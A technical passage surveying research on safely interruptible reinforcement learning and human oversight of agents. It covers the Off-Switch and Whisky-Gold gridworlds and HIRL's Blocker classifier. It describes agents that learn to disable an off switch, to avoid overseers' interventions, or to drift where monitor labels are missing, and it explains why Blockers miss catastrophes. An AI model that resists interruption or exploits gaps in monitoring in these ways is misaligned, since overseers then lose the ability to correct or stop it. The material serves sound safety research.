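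The function can represent a trainer's block, a mask over forbidden actions or a damaged motor. It can also depend on the agent's whole policy $\pi$, as when a supervisor examines the agent's neural network before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

They then compare Q-learning with two forms of Sarsa. All three move the value of the executed action towards the reward plus the discounted value of a next action, $a'$, and differ only in how they choose $a'$. Q-learning still uses the action with the highest value. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, which is ambiguous when a trainer can override the agent. Virtual Sarsa draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, even if the trainer then sends a different action to the game. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually executed.

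The two-state game shows why this matters. Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values for a game without interruptions. Both states are then worth 2. In the first state, $a$ is worth 2 and $b$ is worth $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$. In the second, $a$ is worth 2 and $b$ is worth $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The agent takes $a$ in the first state and earns 1, and then the trainer forces it to take $b$ in the second. These are the targets for the value of that first action, leaving aside random exploration:

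| Algorithm | Next action $a'$ | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $a$, because it has the highest value | $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ |
| Virtual Sarsa | $a$, because the agent's policy chooses it | $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ |
| Empirical Sarsa | $b$, because the trainer forced it | $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ |

The interruption doesn't change the value of the first action under Q-learning or virtual Sarsa. Under empirical Sarsa, the targets for that action average 1.75 if the trainer interrupts half the time. This is below the 1.9 for $b$, so the agent starts to avoid the second state.

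Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the game without overrides if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. For virtual Sarsa, random exploration must also fade out. Orseau and Armstrong had already proved this for interruptions. Their "Safe-Sarsa", a repaired version of ordinary Sarsa, uses the same update as virtual Sarsa.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for a possible override of the current action. Its values estimate what each action is worth if it is executed, so an action can keep a high value even though the trainer always blocks it. The agent therefore avoids states where overrides reduce its reward, but if it ends up in one anyway, it still proposes the blocked action.

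Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable policy to converge to. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the agent can gain 2 points and finish, lose 2 points and finish, or gain 1 point and choose again. The override changes the third action into the second, but only if the policy picks the third with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes picks another action, the third is worth at least 2.8 and looks best. Once the policy always picks the third, the override begins, the third action's value falls to −0.8, and the first looks best, so no policy is optimal under the values it produces.

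### Searching directly for total reward

Some methods, such as evolution strategies, learn from the total reward of whole episodes rather than from individual transitions. They try many slightly different policies, measure how much reward each collects, and move towards the better ones. If an override lowers the total, the search favours policies that avoid being overridden, by whatever means.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy can reduce the effect of overrides. It can lead the agent to states where overrides do less harm, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can change what the agent proposes so that the override isn't triggered. Evolution strategies can find both kinds of policy, empirical Sarsa can find only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa can find neither. In an experiment with a simulated supervisor, only evolution strategies found the policy that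 earned the most reward.

Part of Langlois and Everitt's analysis uses influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision problem. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that two people can read the same graph differently and reach opposite conclusions about what a system has an incentive to influence, and it lists Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications affected. The convergence proofs don't depend on the graphs, so this criticism doesn't affect the results for Q-learning and the two forms of Sarsa.

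Kenton and colleagues also point out that a trained policy usually stops adapting once training ends. An agent that avoids overrides does so because training shaped its policy that way, so it will not adjust if the trainer starts to intervene in different places after the policy is frozen.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two small games that illustrate the choice between ignoring overrides and adapting to them. In both, the agent loses one point per step, earns 50 points for reaching a goal, and has at most 100 steps.

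In the Off-Switch game, the agent must go through a narrow corridor to reach the goal. One square of the corridor has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption that holds the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can first make a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but the designers want the agent not to press it.

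In the Whisky-Gold game, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to the gold. The whisky earns 5 points, but from then on 90% of the agent's moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to account for the later loss of control and walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on slightly modified versions of these games. They shrank the whisky grid to make learning easier. Moving at random is only a slight disadvantage on a small grid, so they also biased the random moves away from the gold.

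| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm got one game right and the other wrong. Q-learning leaves the button alone because it values the corridor as if no interruption could happen there. It likewise values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies account for the loss of control in both games. Virtual Sarsa's results were less steady than the table shows. In the Off-Switch game, individual runs switched between the two strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

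### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" are the wrong labels

Leike and colleagues had explained this pattern by the fact that Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa on-policy.

Their experiments with neural networks seemed to agree. They trained A2C, an on-policy algorithm related to the A3C agents in the Pong experiment, and Rainbow, an off-policy extension of DQN. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. They tested only Rainbow in the whisky game, because A2C does not explore in a way that the whisky could alter. Standard Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version with a Sarsa update walked around it.

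Langlois and Everitt show that classifying an algorithm as on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict how it responds to being overridden. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy in the sense that it draws the next action from the agent's current policy, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but they respond differently from each other. Saying that virtual Sarsa stops being on-policy once a trainer chooses some of the executed actions would make the classification depend on whether anyone is intervening. What goes into an algorithm's update is a more useful guide to its behaviour.

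Leike and colleagues' own experiments support this. Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, which add up the rewards from several executed steps before estimating the value of the rest. With three-step returns, the update included rewards from the random moves after drinking, so the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues turned multi-step returns off for this reason. Engineers usually choose the number of steps to speed up learning, and may not realise that it also affects how the agent responds to overrides.

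### Recording the proposed action reverses the result

The proofs above about Q-learning assume that the stored transition contains the executed action. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after Leike and colleagues made a small change to their program so that it recorded this action. For example, when the agent tried to go left and the interruption made it go up, the program recorded "up".

If the program records "left" instead, the override becomes part of the environment. Going left then seems to move the agent up sometimes, just as a step on ice sometimes ends in a slip. Q-learning finds the best policy for the game described by its data, so the policy it learns takes the trainer's overrides into account.

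The two-state game shows the effect. Suppose the trainer forces the agent to take $b$ in the second state half the time, but the program always records the proposed $a$. The targets for $a$ in that state are then $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ without an interruption and $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ with one, so its value falls towards 1.5. No other action there is worth more. The value of going there from the first state therefore falls towards

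$$1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.75$$

which is again below the 1.9 for staying put. Q-learning now avoids the interruption just as empirical Sarsa did.

This matters for HIRL, whose Space Invaders agent used a form of Q-learning. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible doesn't apply to HIRL, because HIRL attaches a penalty to the action the agent proposed. Recording the executed action instead would not restore the proof unless the penalty was also removed. If the penalty stayed, the agent would learn that the safe replacement action loses points.

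An engineer can also record different overrides differently. If the program records the proposed action after the whisky and the executed action at the off switch, Q-learning can learn the intended behaviour in both games. This works as long as the override depends only on the state and the action the agent proposes there. If the supervisor's decision also depends on the rest of the policy, as when someone inspects the whole network, no ordinary transition can represent that decision.

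The program can record an intervention as an executed action only if the agent could have taken that action itself. For example, it can record a trainer turning a robot's steering wheel, because the robot could have chosen the same movement. If the trainer instead lifts the robot and puts it down in another room, the engineer has to find another way to keep the intervention from affecting the learned values.

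### When an agent should ignore overrides

If the trainer will eventually leave, the agent should usually learn as if the trainer were already gone. The warehouse robot may later work under a roof, where nobody has to fetch it, and the habit of staying inside would then serve no purpose. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a car that a supervisor keeps on the road during training but not afterwards, so its policy must not rely on the supervisor's corrections.

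But ignoring overrides is safe only if the reward function is correct without them, and Orseau and Armstrong explicitly assume that the operator has designed a correct one. In Pong, for example, the agent can learn about the forbidden zone only through the trainer's interventions. A safely interruptible algorithm is designed to discard that information, so the agent would have no reason to stay out of the zone once the trainer left.

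If a constraint is permanent, such as a broken motor or a Blocker that will always stay in place, the agent can do better by planning for it. A delivery robot that can't turn left should choose a route with right turns, but a robot using Q-learning on executed actions would keep planning routes it can't complete.

An agent can adapt to a permanent constraint by working within it or by removing it. In the Off-Switch game, empirical Sarsa learns to press the button that disables the off switch because that earns more reward. The same learning rule that makes an agent plan around a broken motor can make it disable a safety device if a button for that is within reach. Designers have to keep the button out of reach or penalize the agent for pressing it, because choosing a different algorithm doesn't solve this problem.

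One intermediate case remains unresolved, in which people switch the agent off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should not resist this, but it should finish or secure whatever it is doing beforehand. An agent that ignores interruptions will be caught halfway through a task every night. Orseau and Armstrong, who mention this case, suggest that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

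### Limits of the proofs

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply only when the agent stores its values in a table. They also assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Frequent blocking can break this assumption even if the agent explores at random, because the trainer can override random actions too.

Orseau and Armstrong meet the condition by letting some interruptions fail, with the probability $\theta$ that an interruption takes effect rising towards 1 but staying below it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps. A smaller $c$ reduces this share, but not to zero. Some failures may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for HIRL, which is meant to block every catastrophic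 action.

Another limit appears when several agents learn side by side. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars and reduces their reward, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake even when the road is snowy.

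If two cars both use Q-learning and each records only its own actions, an override of one appears in the other's data as a change in the traffic. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners are not safely interruptible, even in a game with a single state. They propose telling every agent when any agent has been interrupted, and leaving those steps out of the learning data.

In a neural network, one update can shift many values, so interruptions can affect the agent in states where they never happened. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest sampling more often from periods when nobody has interrupted the agent for a while, but do not test this.

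The proofs do not cover policy-gradient methods such as PPO either, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, on a game with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Their override made an action less likely to be executed the more the agent favoured it.

Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa kept choosing the first action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies learned to propose mostly the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor benefited from adapting to it. Langlois and Everitt did not work out why.

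### Later work with neural networks

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action model to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. The agent is a simulated drone that flies to a destination through moving traffic. It learns with PPO and has a memory that summarises its past observations. A remote pilot or a safety system can temporarily take control.

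During a takeover, the drone's policy keeps proposing actions that the drone does not carry out. Conrad and colleagues leave these steps out of the policy update, because the proposed actions did not produce the rewards that followed. The critic still learns from these steps. This prevents the algorithm from crediting the wrong action, but it doesn't make the agent ignore overrides the way Q-learning does, because the update for the steps just before a takeover still includes rewards earned during it. In their training runs, the takeovers came at random times, so the drone had no particular place to avoid.

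They also found that the drone's memory keeps changing during a takeover, based on observations that someone else's manoeuvres produced. This problem cannot arise with a table of values. To measure the effect, they flew each simulated mission twice from the same starting conditions, once with a takeover and once without. The takeovers made it harder to recover information about the task from the drone's memory, and collisions became more likely after the drone regained control.

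Conrad and colleagues then gave the agent its last proposed action and a signal showing whether someone had replaced it. They tried three ways of combining this information with the agent's memory. The best reduced collisions after takeovers by 74% compared with the standard design, without impairing normal flight. The standard agent had experienced the same kinds of takeover in training, so practice alone does not explain the difference. Hiding overrides from an agent may keep them from affecting the values it learns, but an agent with a memory may need to know about them to resume its task safely.

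In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study agents trained only to avoid interventions, with a reward of −1 when a person intervenes and 0 otherwise. In their example, an agent is supposed to learn to land a spacecraft, and a supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The agent can avoid every intervention by never approaching the ground, and it learned to do this when trained with an existing method called RLIF.

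This objective works better when the interventions carry more information about the task. If the supervisor steps in at every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all interventions. But many policies avoid intervention if the supervisor forbids only a single action in a single state, and most of them may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, in the limit, RLIF chooses among these policies only by making its actions as random as possible. They landed the spacecraft with their own method, which also rewards the agent for staying close to an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task.

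## Where a blocked agent stops exploring: the Space Invaders case

The spacecraft that never landed got no reward for landing, so it lost no reward by staying away from the ground. The Space Invaders agent was rewarded for its real task, hitting invaders, but it still kept away from most of the screen.

Saunders and colleagues describe the case in one paragraph of an appendix. The ship starts at the left of the screen, near the leftmost of three barriers. Whenever the agent tried to shoot that barrier, the trainers blocked the shot. The agent responded by staying to the left of the barrier, where it got no penalty, and for many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier.

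The trainers blocked only shots at the barriers, and they removed only "fire" from a blocked action, so the ship could still move to the right. The agent could have passed under the barrier at any time without a penalty, as long as it did not shoot. The avoidance lasted for many episodes but was not permanent. For this agent, an episode ended with each lost life, so "many episodes" may mean fewer complete games than it seems to.

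Saunders and colleagues were mainly worried about gaps in their labels. The Blocker learns from the actions the trainer sees, and an agent that stays on the left provides no examples of shots at the other two barriers. They estimated that collecting such examples would take 70 hours of labelling, while their whole oversight phase took 4.5 hours. They solved the problem by varying the ship's starting position during oversight, alternating between the left, the centre and the right. Afterwards, every episode started at the left again.

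### How a penalty for shooting keeps the agent away from a place

The trainers penalised shots rather than positions, so it is not obvious why the agent avoided a whole area. With a table of values, Q-learning could lower the value of shooting under the barrier without lowering the value of moving there. It values the step that takes the ship under the barrier using only the best action available there. Suppose three of the six actions there fire, and their values have fallen to −1, while the other three are still at 0. The best action is still worth 0, so the value of stepping under the barrier is no lower than before.

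But the area could become unattractive in at least two ways, though Saunders and colleagues tested neither. One is that the agent earns its points by shooting, and it cannot do that under the barrier. Suppose it expects a discounted reward of 3 from shooting on the left, and crossing to the other side takes ten moves without scoring. Even if the other side is just as good, going there is worth only $0.99^{10} \times 3 = 2.71$. The agent has no reason to cross unless it already knows that the other side is better.

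The other is that a neural network does not store each value separately, so an update that lowers the value of "fire" under the barrier can also lower the value of "move right" on similar screens.

Either way, the avoidance can then keep itself going:

1. The agent proposes a shot at the left barrier, the trainer blocks it, and the penalty goes into memory.
2. The agent's value estimates fall for that shot and for nearby states.
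3. The agent goes there less often.
4. It stores few new transitions from under the barrier and none from beyond it, so nothing corrects the low estimates.
5. The trainer sees no shots at the other barriers and cannot label any.

Overestimates don't last as long as underestimates. An agent that overestimates an action tries it, earns less than expected and lowers the estimate, but it may never try an action it underestimates, in which case it won't correct that estimate.

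The penalty on proposed shots is probably also why the agent, which used a form of Q-learning, responded to the blocks at all. This is an inference, because Saunders and colleagues report no run that tested it by blocking the same shots, recording only the executed actions and giving no penalty.

Avoiding an option can also lower the reward an agent would actually get from it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for a small model in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*. A network with limited capacity has to overlap some of the features it stores, and it fits its data best by overlapping those that rarely matter together. In the model, an agent chooses between two branches, A and B, and A's base reward is 0.5 higher. If the agent always takes B, its network merges two features that it would need to tell apart in A. A would then earn −0.5, while B earns 0.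 If the network had adapted to A, A would earn 0.5.

This agent would choose the worse branch even if it measured both returns perfectly. Occasionally taking the better branch wouldn't help either, because in this example that branch earns less until the agent takes it about 44% of the time. But the model has no trainer, and it assumes a network too small to represent all its features separately. It's unclear whether the Space Invaders agent's network was that limited.

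### How long it takes to get back by chance

Random exploration should eventually bring the agent back to the places it avoids. To illustrate how long this can take, with invented numbers, suppose the ship needs three rightward moves in a row to get past the left barrier, and two of its six actions move it right. An agent that plays completely at random has a $(1/3)^3$, or 1 in 27, chance of making three such moves in a row.

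Now suppose that the agent prefers to stay on the left and moves back there whenever it isn't exploring. It picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, so the chance of three rightward moves in a row is

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)^3$$

If it explores 1% of the time, this is 1 in 27 million. Saunders and colleagues labelled about 10,000 frames of Space Invaders an hour. If each frame were one decision, a trainer working at that pace would have to wait this long on average:

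| Exploration rate | Chance of three rightward moves in a row | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 27 | 14 seconds |
| 10% | 1 in 27,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 1% | 1 in 27 million | 2,700 hours |

At the 1% rate, each extra move the ship needs makes the wait about 300 times longer. Over the 2.5 million steps that the real agent trained for, the agent in the last row would have about a 9% chance of getting past the barrier even once.

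A real agent's estimates keep changing as its network learns, so it may move to the right for reasons other than random exploration. That would fit with avoidance that lasts for many episodes and then ends.

### What the theory requires

The convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Occasional random actions no longer ensure this once a trainer can override them. Langlois and Everitt point out that no general rule guarantees enough exploration in this case.

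For interruptions, Orseau and Armstrong do have such a rule. They show that interrupting an agent with certainty in some situations can prevent it from ever reaching the best policy, so they let a shrinking share of interruptions fail. Besides the schedule given earlier, they offer one that depends on how often the agent has visited the state. On the $n$-th visit, the agent explores with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ and an interruption fails with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants of at most 1. If there are $m$ actions, the probability that a given action is executed on that visit is at least

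$$\frac{1}{m} \times \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{cc'}{mn}$$

Adding this up over all visits gives a multiple of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit, so the agent will try the action infinitely often. If both probabilities shrank like $1/n$ instead, the sum would be a multiple of $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$, which never exceeds 1.65, so the agent might stop trying the action for good.

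However, the rule guarantees only very slow exploration. With six actions and both constants equal to 1, it guarantees an average of 1.2 tries of each action in the first thousand visits to a state, and 2.4 in the first million.

HIRL breaks the condition on purpose, but this doesn't explain why the agent stayed on the left, because the trainers never overrode a move to the right. As long as the agent keeps exploring 1% of the time, it will in theory cross the screen infinitely often, but the first crossing may come long after the trainer has stopped supervising.

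### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for this case is one paragraph about one game. Saunders and colleagues do not say how many episodes the avoidance lasted, how often the ship visited each part of the screen, or whether they saw it in more than one agent. The 2018 version of their paper omits the case.

They also don't describe a comparison with an agent that started at the left and played without blocks. Such an agent might have stayed near the left for a while too, because random moves to the left and right largely cancel out. Suppose the middle barrier is 20 moves from the left edge. A player who heads straight for it arrives after 20 decisions, but an agent that moves left, moves right or stays put with equal probability needs 630 on average and may well lose its life first.

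The published settings make the case harder to interpret. The agent plays at random for its first 25,000 steps, and its exploration rate then falls steadily to 1% at step 1,250,000. Learning begins only at step 50,000, but the trainers labelled only about 40,000 frames. Under this schedule, the agent would have learned nothing from its penalties by the time the trainers finished, and about 99% of its actions would still have been random. Even after 70 hours of labelling, or about 700,000 frames, it would have chosen 45% of its actions at random.

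So either the agent had different settings during oversight, or slow random drift caused some of what the trainers saw. Saunders and colleagues don't say which schedule applied. They watched the agent and blamed the penalty, which is some evidence for that explanation, and it is consistent with how the algorithm works. The case illustrates the avoidance loop well, but it is weak evidence of how common or long-lasting the loop is.

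### Changing where the agent starts

Starting the ship in the centre or at the right solves the problem directly, because the agent no longer has to reach those positions by its own choices. It also leaves the task the same, since the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent reached that state.

Varied starts can help an agent even if it will later always begin in the same place. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) cites Kakade and Langford, who showed in 2002 that under certain conditions, spreading the starts more evenly over the states improves performance from the original start. Saunders and colleagues did something close to this when they went back to the normal start after the oversight phase. They do not report whether their agent then used the whole screen.

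Several later experiments support varied starts, though none involves a trainer who blocks actions. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compared agents with and without random resets on tasks that never end. The agents with resets had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reset at each step, and overall they learned significantly better policies. In one task, in which a simulated humanoid learns to stand up, the agent without resets seemed to be stuck in a small region of states, although it could have reached every other state from there.

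But an agent can also score better by seeing less. In the same study, resets helped a simulated swimmer by keeping it close to its starting position, so that it had less to explore.

Shi and colleagues found that giving agents access to training states their policies had neglected can improve their play in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid games. In a simpler task, the extra access raised returns even when the part of the network that encodes observations could not change. The agents therefore gained from the missing experience itself as well as from a better encoding.

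Langlois and Everitt used a similar trick in their experiment with a simulated supervisor. The agent chose between two situations, but 10% of the time the program sent it to the other one. This ensured that the agent kept experiencing both, whichever it preferred.

The choice of starting states also matters. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tested agents that learned from an expert's demonstrations and started from states the expert had visited. Agents that started from states in short demonstrations, which stayed closer to the goal, did about as well as agents that used states from all the demonstrations, so good coverage does not require every state. When the starting states came from long demonstrations, the agent failed to solve the task.

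The order in which an agent practises parts of a game can also make a difference. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent on this difficult Atari game by starting it near the end of a person's recorded game and gradually moving the start back to the beginning. They found this gradual change vital for getting any benefit from the recording.

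### Who chooses the starting states

A program can also choose the starting states. In *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), a second learning agent, the teacher, picks one of 11 starting positions in a maze for its student. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes how training for agents that operate computers through the screen now often restarts from the middle of a task. Some methods restart from a decision the agent was very uncertain about. In another, a teacher looks for the first harmful mistake, and training restarts from there.

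These restarts for computer-using agents come from past attempts. If a Space Invaders agent never leaves the left side, restarts from its own past attempts would only put it back on the left side. Saunders and Sastry could do better because they knew there were three barriers and that the agent had been to only one.

In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021) let people choose the state from which to help an agent, though again only from its recent past. Their 49 volunteers watched an agent learn the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They could pause the game, rewind it by up to 50 states and play on from there themselves, for up to ten minutes in all. The agents then trained alone and ended with an average reward of 41, compared with 26 for agents that had no help.

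Burn and colleagues also divided the teachers by how well their agents played right after the lessons. The agents that played worse then ended with a higher average, 42.2 against 39.3. This may be because their teachers had shown them more of the game instead of going straight for the points, but Burn and colleagues did not measure how much of the game each teacher covered. The 1,470 agents in the comparison came from only 49 lessons, so the reported p-value of 0.006 is weaker evidence if the test treated them all as independent.

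They left it to future work to let teachers set up whole practice situations, and suspected that a teacher would need to know both the game and reinforcement learning to do this well. Saunders and Sastry knew both, but a trainer with less experience might not notice that labels from one part of the screen are missing.

### Deliberate visits

Changing where the agent starts is easy in a simulator, but a robot may first have to get to the new starting point. In that case, the trainer can steer the agent to the neglected area and then let it continue on its own. This takes the trainer's time, and the transitions from the journey also go into the agent's data.

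If the trainer only needs labels, a different agent can visit the centre and right barriers. For example, a simple program could move the ship back and forth across the screen and fire at random while the trainer labels its shots. The Blocker would then have examples for all three barriers. However, the original agent would learn nothing about those areas from this, and might keep avoiding them.

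Saunders and colleagues similarly recommend agents that explore systematically and aggressively at first, so that the trainer soon sees many attempted catastrophes. An engineer could also train an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes.

### Exploration bonuses

In Space Invaders, a bonus for reaching rarely visited states could outweigh the reward the agent gives up by crossing under the barrier. But the bonus also leads the agent to the situations for which the Blocker has the fewest examples, so it is safer to use while a person is still watching.

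*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) attaches a bonus to human corrections instead. A person's actions while controlling the robot earn extra reward, so the robot explores in the direction those actions suggest. An ordinary learning algorithm would also spread this bonus to the robot's earlier actions. Suppose the bonus is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and there are no other rewards. The correction would then be worth 1 and the mistake that led to it 0.9, so the robot would learn to make mistakes.

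Q-OIL avoids this by making two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other includes only the task's own reward, and the algorithm uses it to value everything after the current step, so the mistake before a correction is worth 0 while the correction is still worth 1. In simulation and on real robots, Q-OIL reached success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

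A penalty can spread backwards in the same way, from the blocked shot to the moves that brought the ship under the barrier. Separate estimates might let the agent learn not to shoot there without also learning not to go there. This is speculation, because Teegavarapu and colleagues tested only bonuses for corrections.

### Letting some mistakes happen

Sometimes the trainer can intervene less. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives robot operators a procedure for this. After a serious deviation, the operator lets the robot explore on its own within safety limits. If the same deviation happens twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier the next time, at the point where the deviation began. After five failed attempts in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task. The procedure is based on experience during the experiments, where independent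 exploration often worked better than frequent guidance. It has not been compared with other procedures, and operators can't follow it strictly in practice.

Letting mistakes happen is acceptable only if the harm is tolerable, as it usually is in a simulator. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders notes that one can let a simulated catastrophe happen and intervene afterwards.

Letting some shots through might not have helped much in Space Invaders, though, because the agent scores nothing for hitting its own barrier. If the trainers had let one in ten of these shots through without a penalty, the average reward for such a shot would have risen only from −1 to −0.9. The agent would have learned what happens when it hits a barrier but would have had little more reason to go near one.

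### When the agent arrives later

An agent may also reach the neglected area only after the trainer has stopped watching. Saunders says in the same interview that if an agent meets some situations only late in training, either a person has to watch the whole time or the system has to recognise new situations and bring the person back. If every Space Invaders episode had started at the left, the Blocker might have had to judge shots at the middle barrier without any labelled examples of them.

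## Labelling actions and training a substitute for the trainer

In HIRL, every decision to block or allow a proposed action also serves as a label for training the Blocker. The labels take no extra work, since the trainer has to watch every frame anyway, but they cover only the actions the agent proposes. If the agent moves left, the label doesn't show whether shooting in that frame would have been a catastrophe.

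### How the Blocker learns from the labels

The Blocker is a convolutional network, a neural network designed for images. Saunders and colleagues gave it a 105 by 80 pixel colour picture of the screen and the proposed action, coded as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking that action. The network needs both because firing is catastrophic under a barrier, but moving is not. It produces a score between 0 and 1, which training moves towards 1 for blocked actions and towards 0 for allowed ones.

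A single image doesn't show movement. This hardly matters for a paddle at the edge of a forbidden zone, but it may have made Road Runner harder, because the danger there depends on which way the Coyote is heading.

Catastrophic actions are also rare in the labels. In Pong, the agent proposed one about every 166 frames, so a network that allowed everything would be right 99.4% of the time. The usual remedy is to give the rare examples more weight. Saunders and colleagues did this in Space Invaders and Road Runner, making the catastrophic examples count as much in total as the safe ones. At Pong's ratio, each catastrophic example would count as much as 165 safe ones.

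Reweighting changes what the score means. Suppose a certain kind of action turns out to be catastrophic with probability $q$, and each catastrophic example has weight $w$. The score that fits the data best is then

$$\frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $w = 165$, an action that is catastrophic only 1% of the time gets a score of 0.625. The network is therefore biased towards blocking even before anyone chooses a threshold.

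### Where to set the threshold

The Blocker stops any action whose score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more catastrophes but also blocks more safe actions. In this invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are catastrophic:

| Threshold | Catastrophes missed | Safe actions blocked | Share of safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 495 | 5% |
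| 0.01 | 0 | 1,485 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 5,940 | 60% |

Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, like the one in the bottom row, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. Here that might mean stopping at 0.01. The Blocker would then miss nothing, but about 94% of its blocks would be unnecessary.

Each needless block deprives the agent of experience, and HIRL's penalty teaches it to avoid a safe action. The harm depends on where the blocks fall. If they are spread thinly over the game, the agent can usually get the same experience a moment later, but if they are concentrated at one spot the agent has to pass, it may never see anything beyond. Needless interventions do even more harm in the emergency-stop setting that Pronovost and colleagues study, because every intervention there ends the episode.

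A Blocker with a zero in the table could also still miss some catastrophes. If it catches all of 100 test examples, its true miss rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that attempted 10,000 catastrophes would cause 300 of them.

### What the labels cost

To estimate the trainer's time, Saunders and colleagues multiply three numbers:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

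Here $t$ is the time the trainer needs per frame, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker, and $\rho$ is the number of frames the trainer has to watch for each such example. The trainer must therefore watch $\rho \times N$ frames, and each takes $t$ seconds.

In Pong, the trainer spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, one frame in 166 contained an attempted catastrophe, and 120 examples were enough:

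$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent like that would take

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

of watching around the clock, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

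A well-behaved agent gives the classifier few examples of catastrophes to learn from. A trainer watching the experienced agent would expect to see 0.2 attempted catastrophes in 4.4 hours, which was long enough with the untrained agent. The penalty makes this worse because it teaches the agent to stop proposing the actions the Blocker needs to learn about. Saunders and colleagues point out that agents that learn from less data can also make labelling take longer, because they stop attempting catastrophes sooner.

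One could leave out the penalty while the trainer is labelling. Under the naive storage scheme described earlier, an agent may keep proposing blocked actions, which is normally a defect but would be useful here. The agent would have to learn to stop proposing them afterwards. Saunders and colleagues did not try this approach.

Faster labelling can save only a limited amount of time. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per frame, and at that speed the second Pong calculation still comes to two weeks of continuous work. They also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, and count walking off a ledge as a catastrophe. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and they estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year. At the Pong trainer's pace, it would take two and a half years without a break.

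The formula assumes all catastrophes are of one kind. If there are several kinds and the Blocker needs examples of each, the rarest kind determines how long the human must spend labelling. In Space Invaders, shots at the two barriers the agent avoided were a rare kind.

### Label errors in Road Runner

Without oversight, the Road Runner agent died 0.005 times per frame, or once every 200 frames. With the first Blocker, the average rate was 0.002, or once every 500 frames. Deaths were rare early in training but became much more frequent later, when the agent drifted into situations the labels did not cover.

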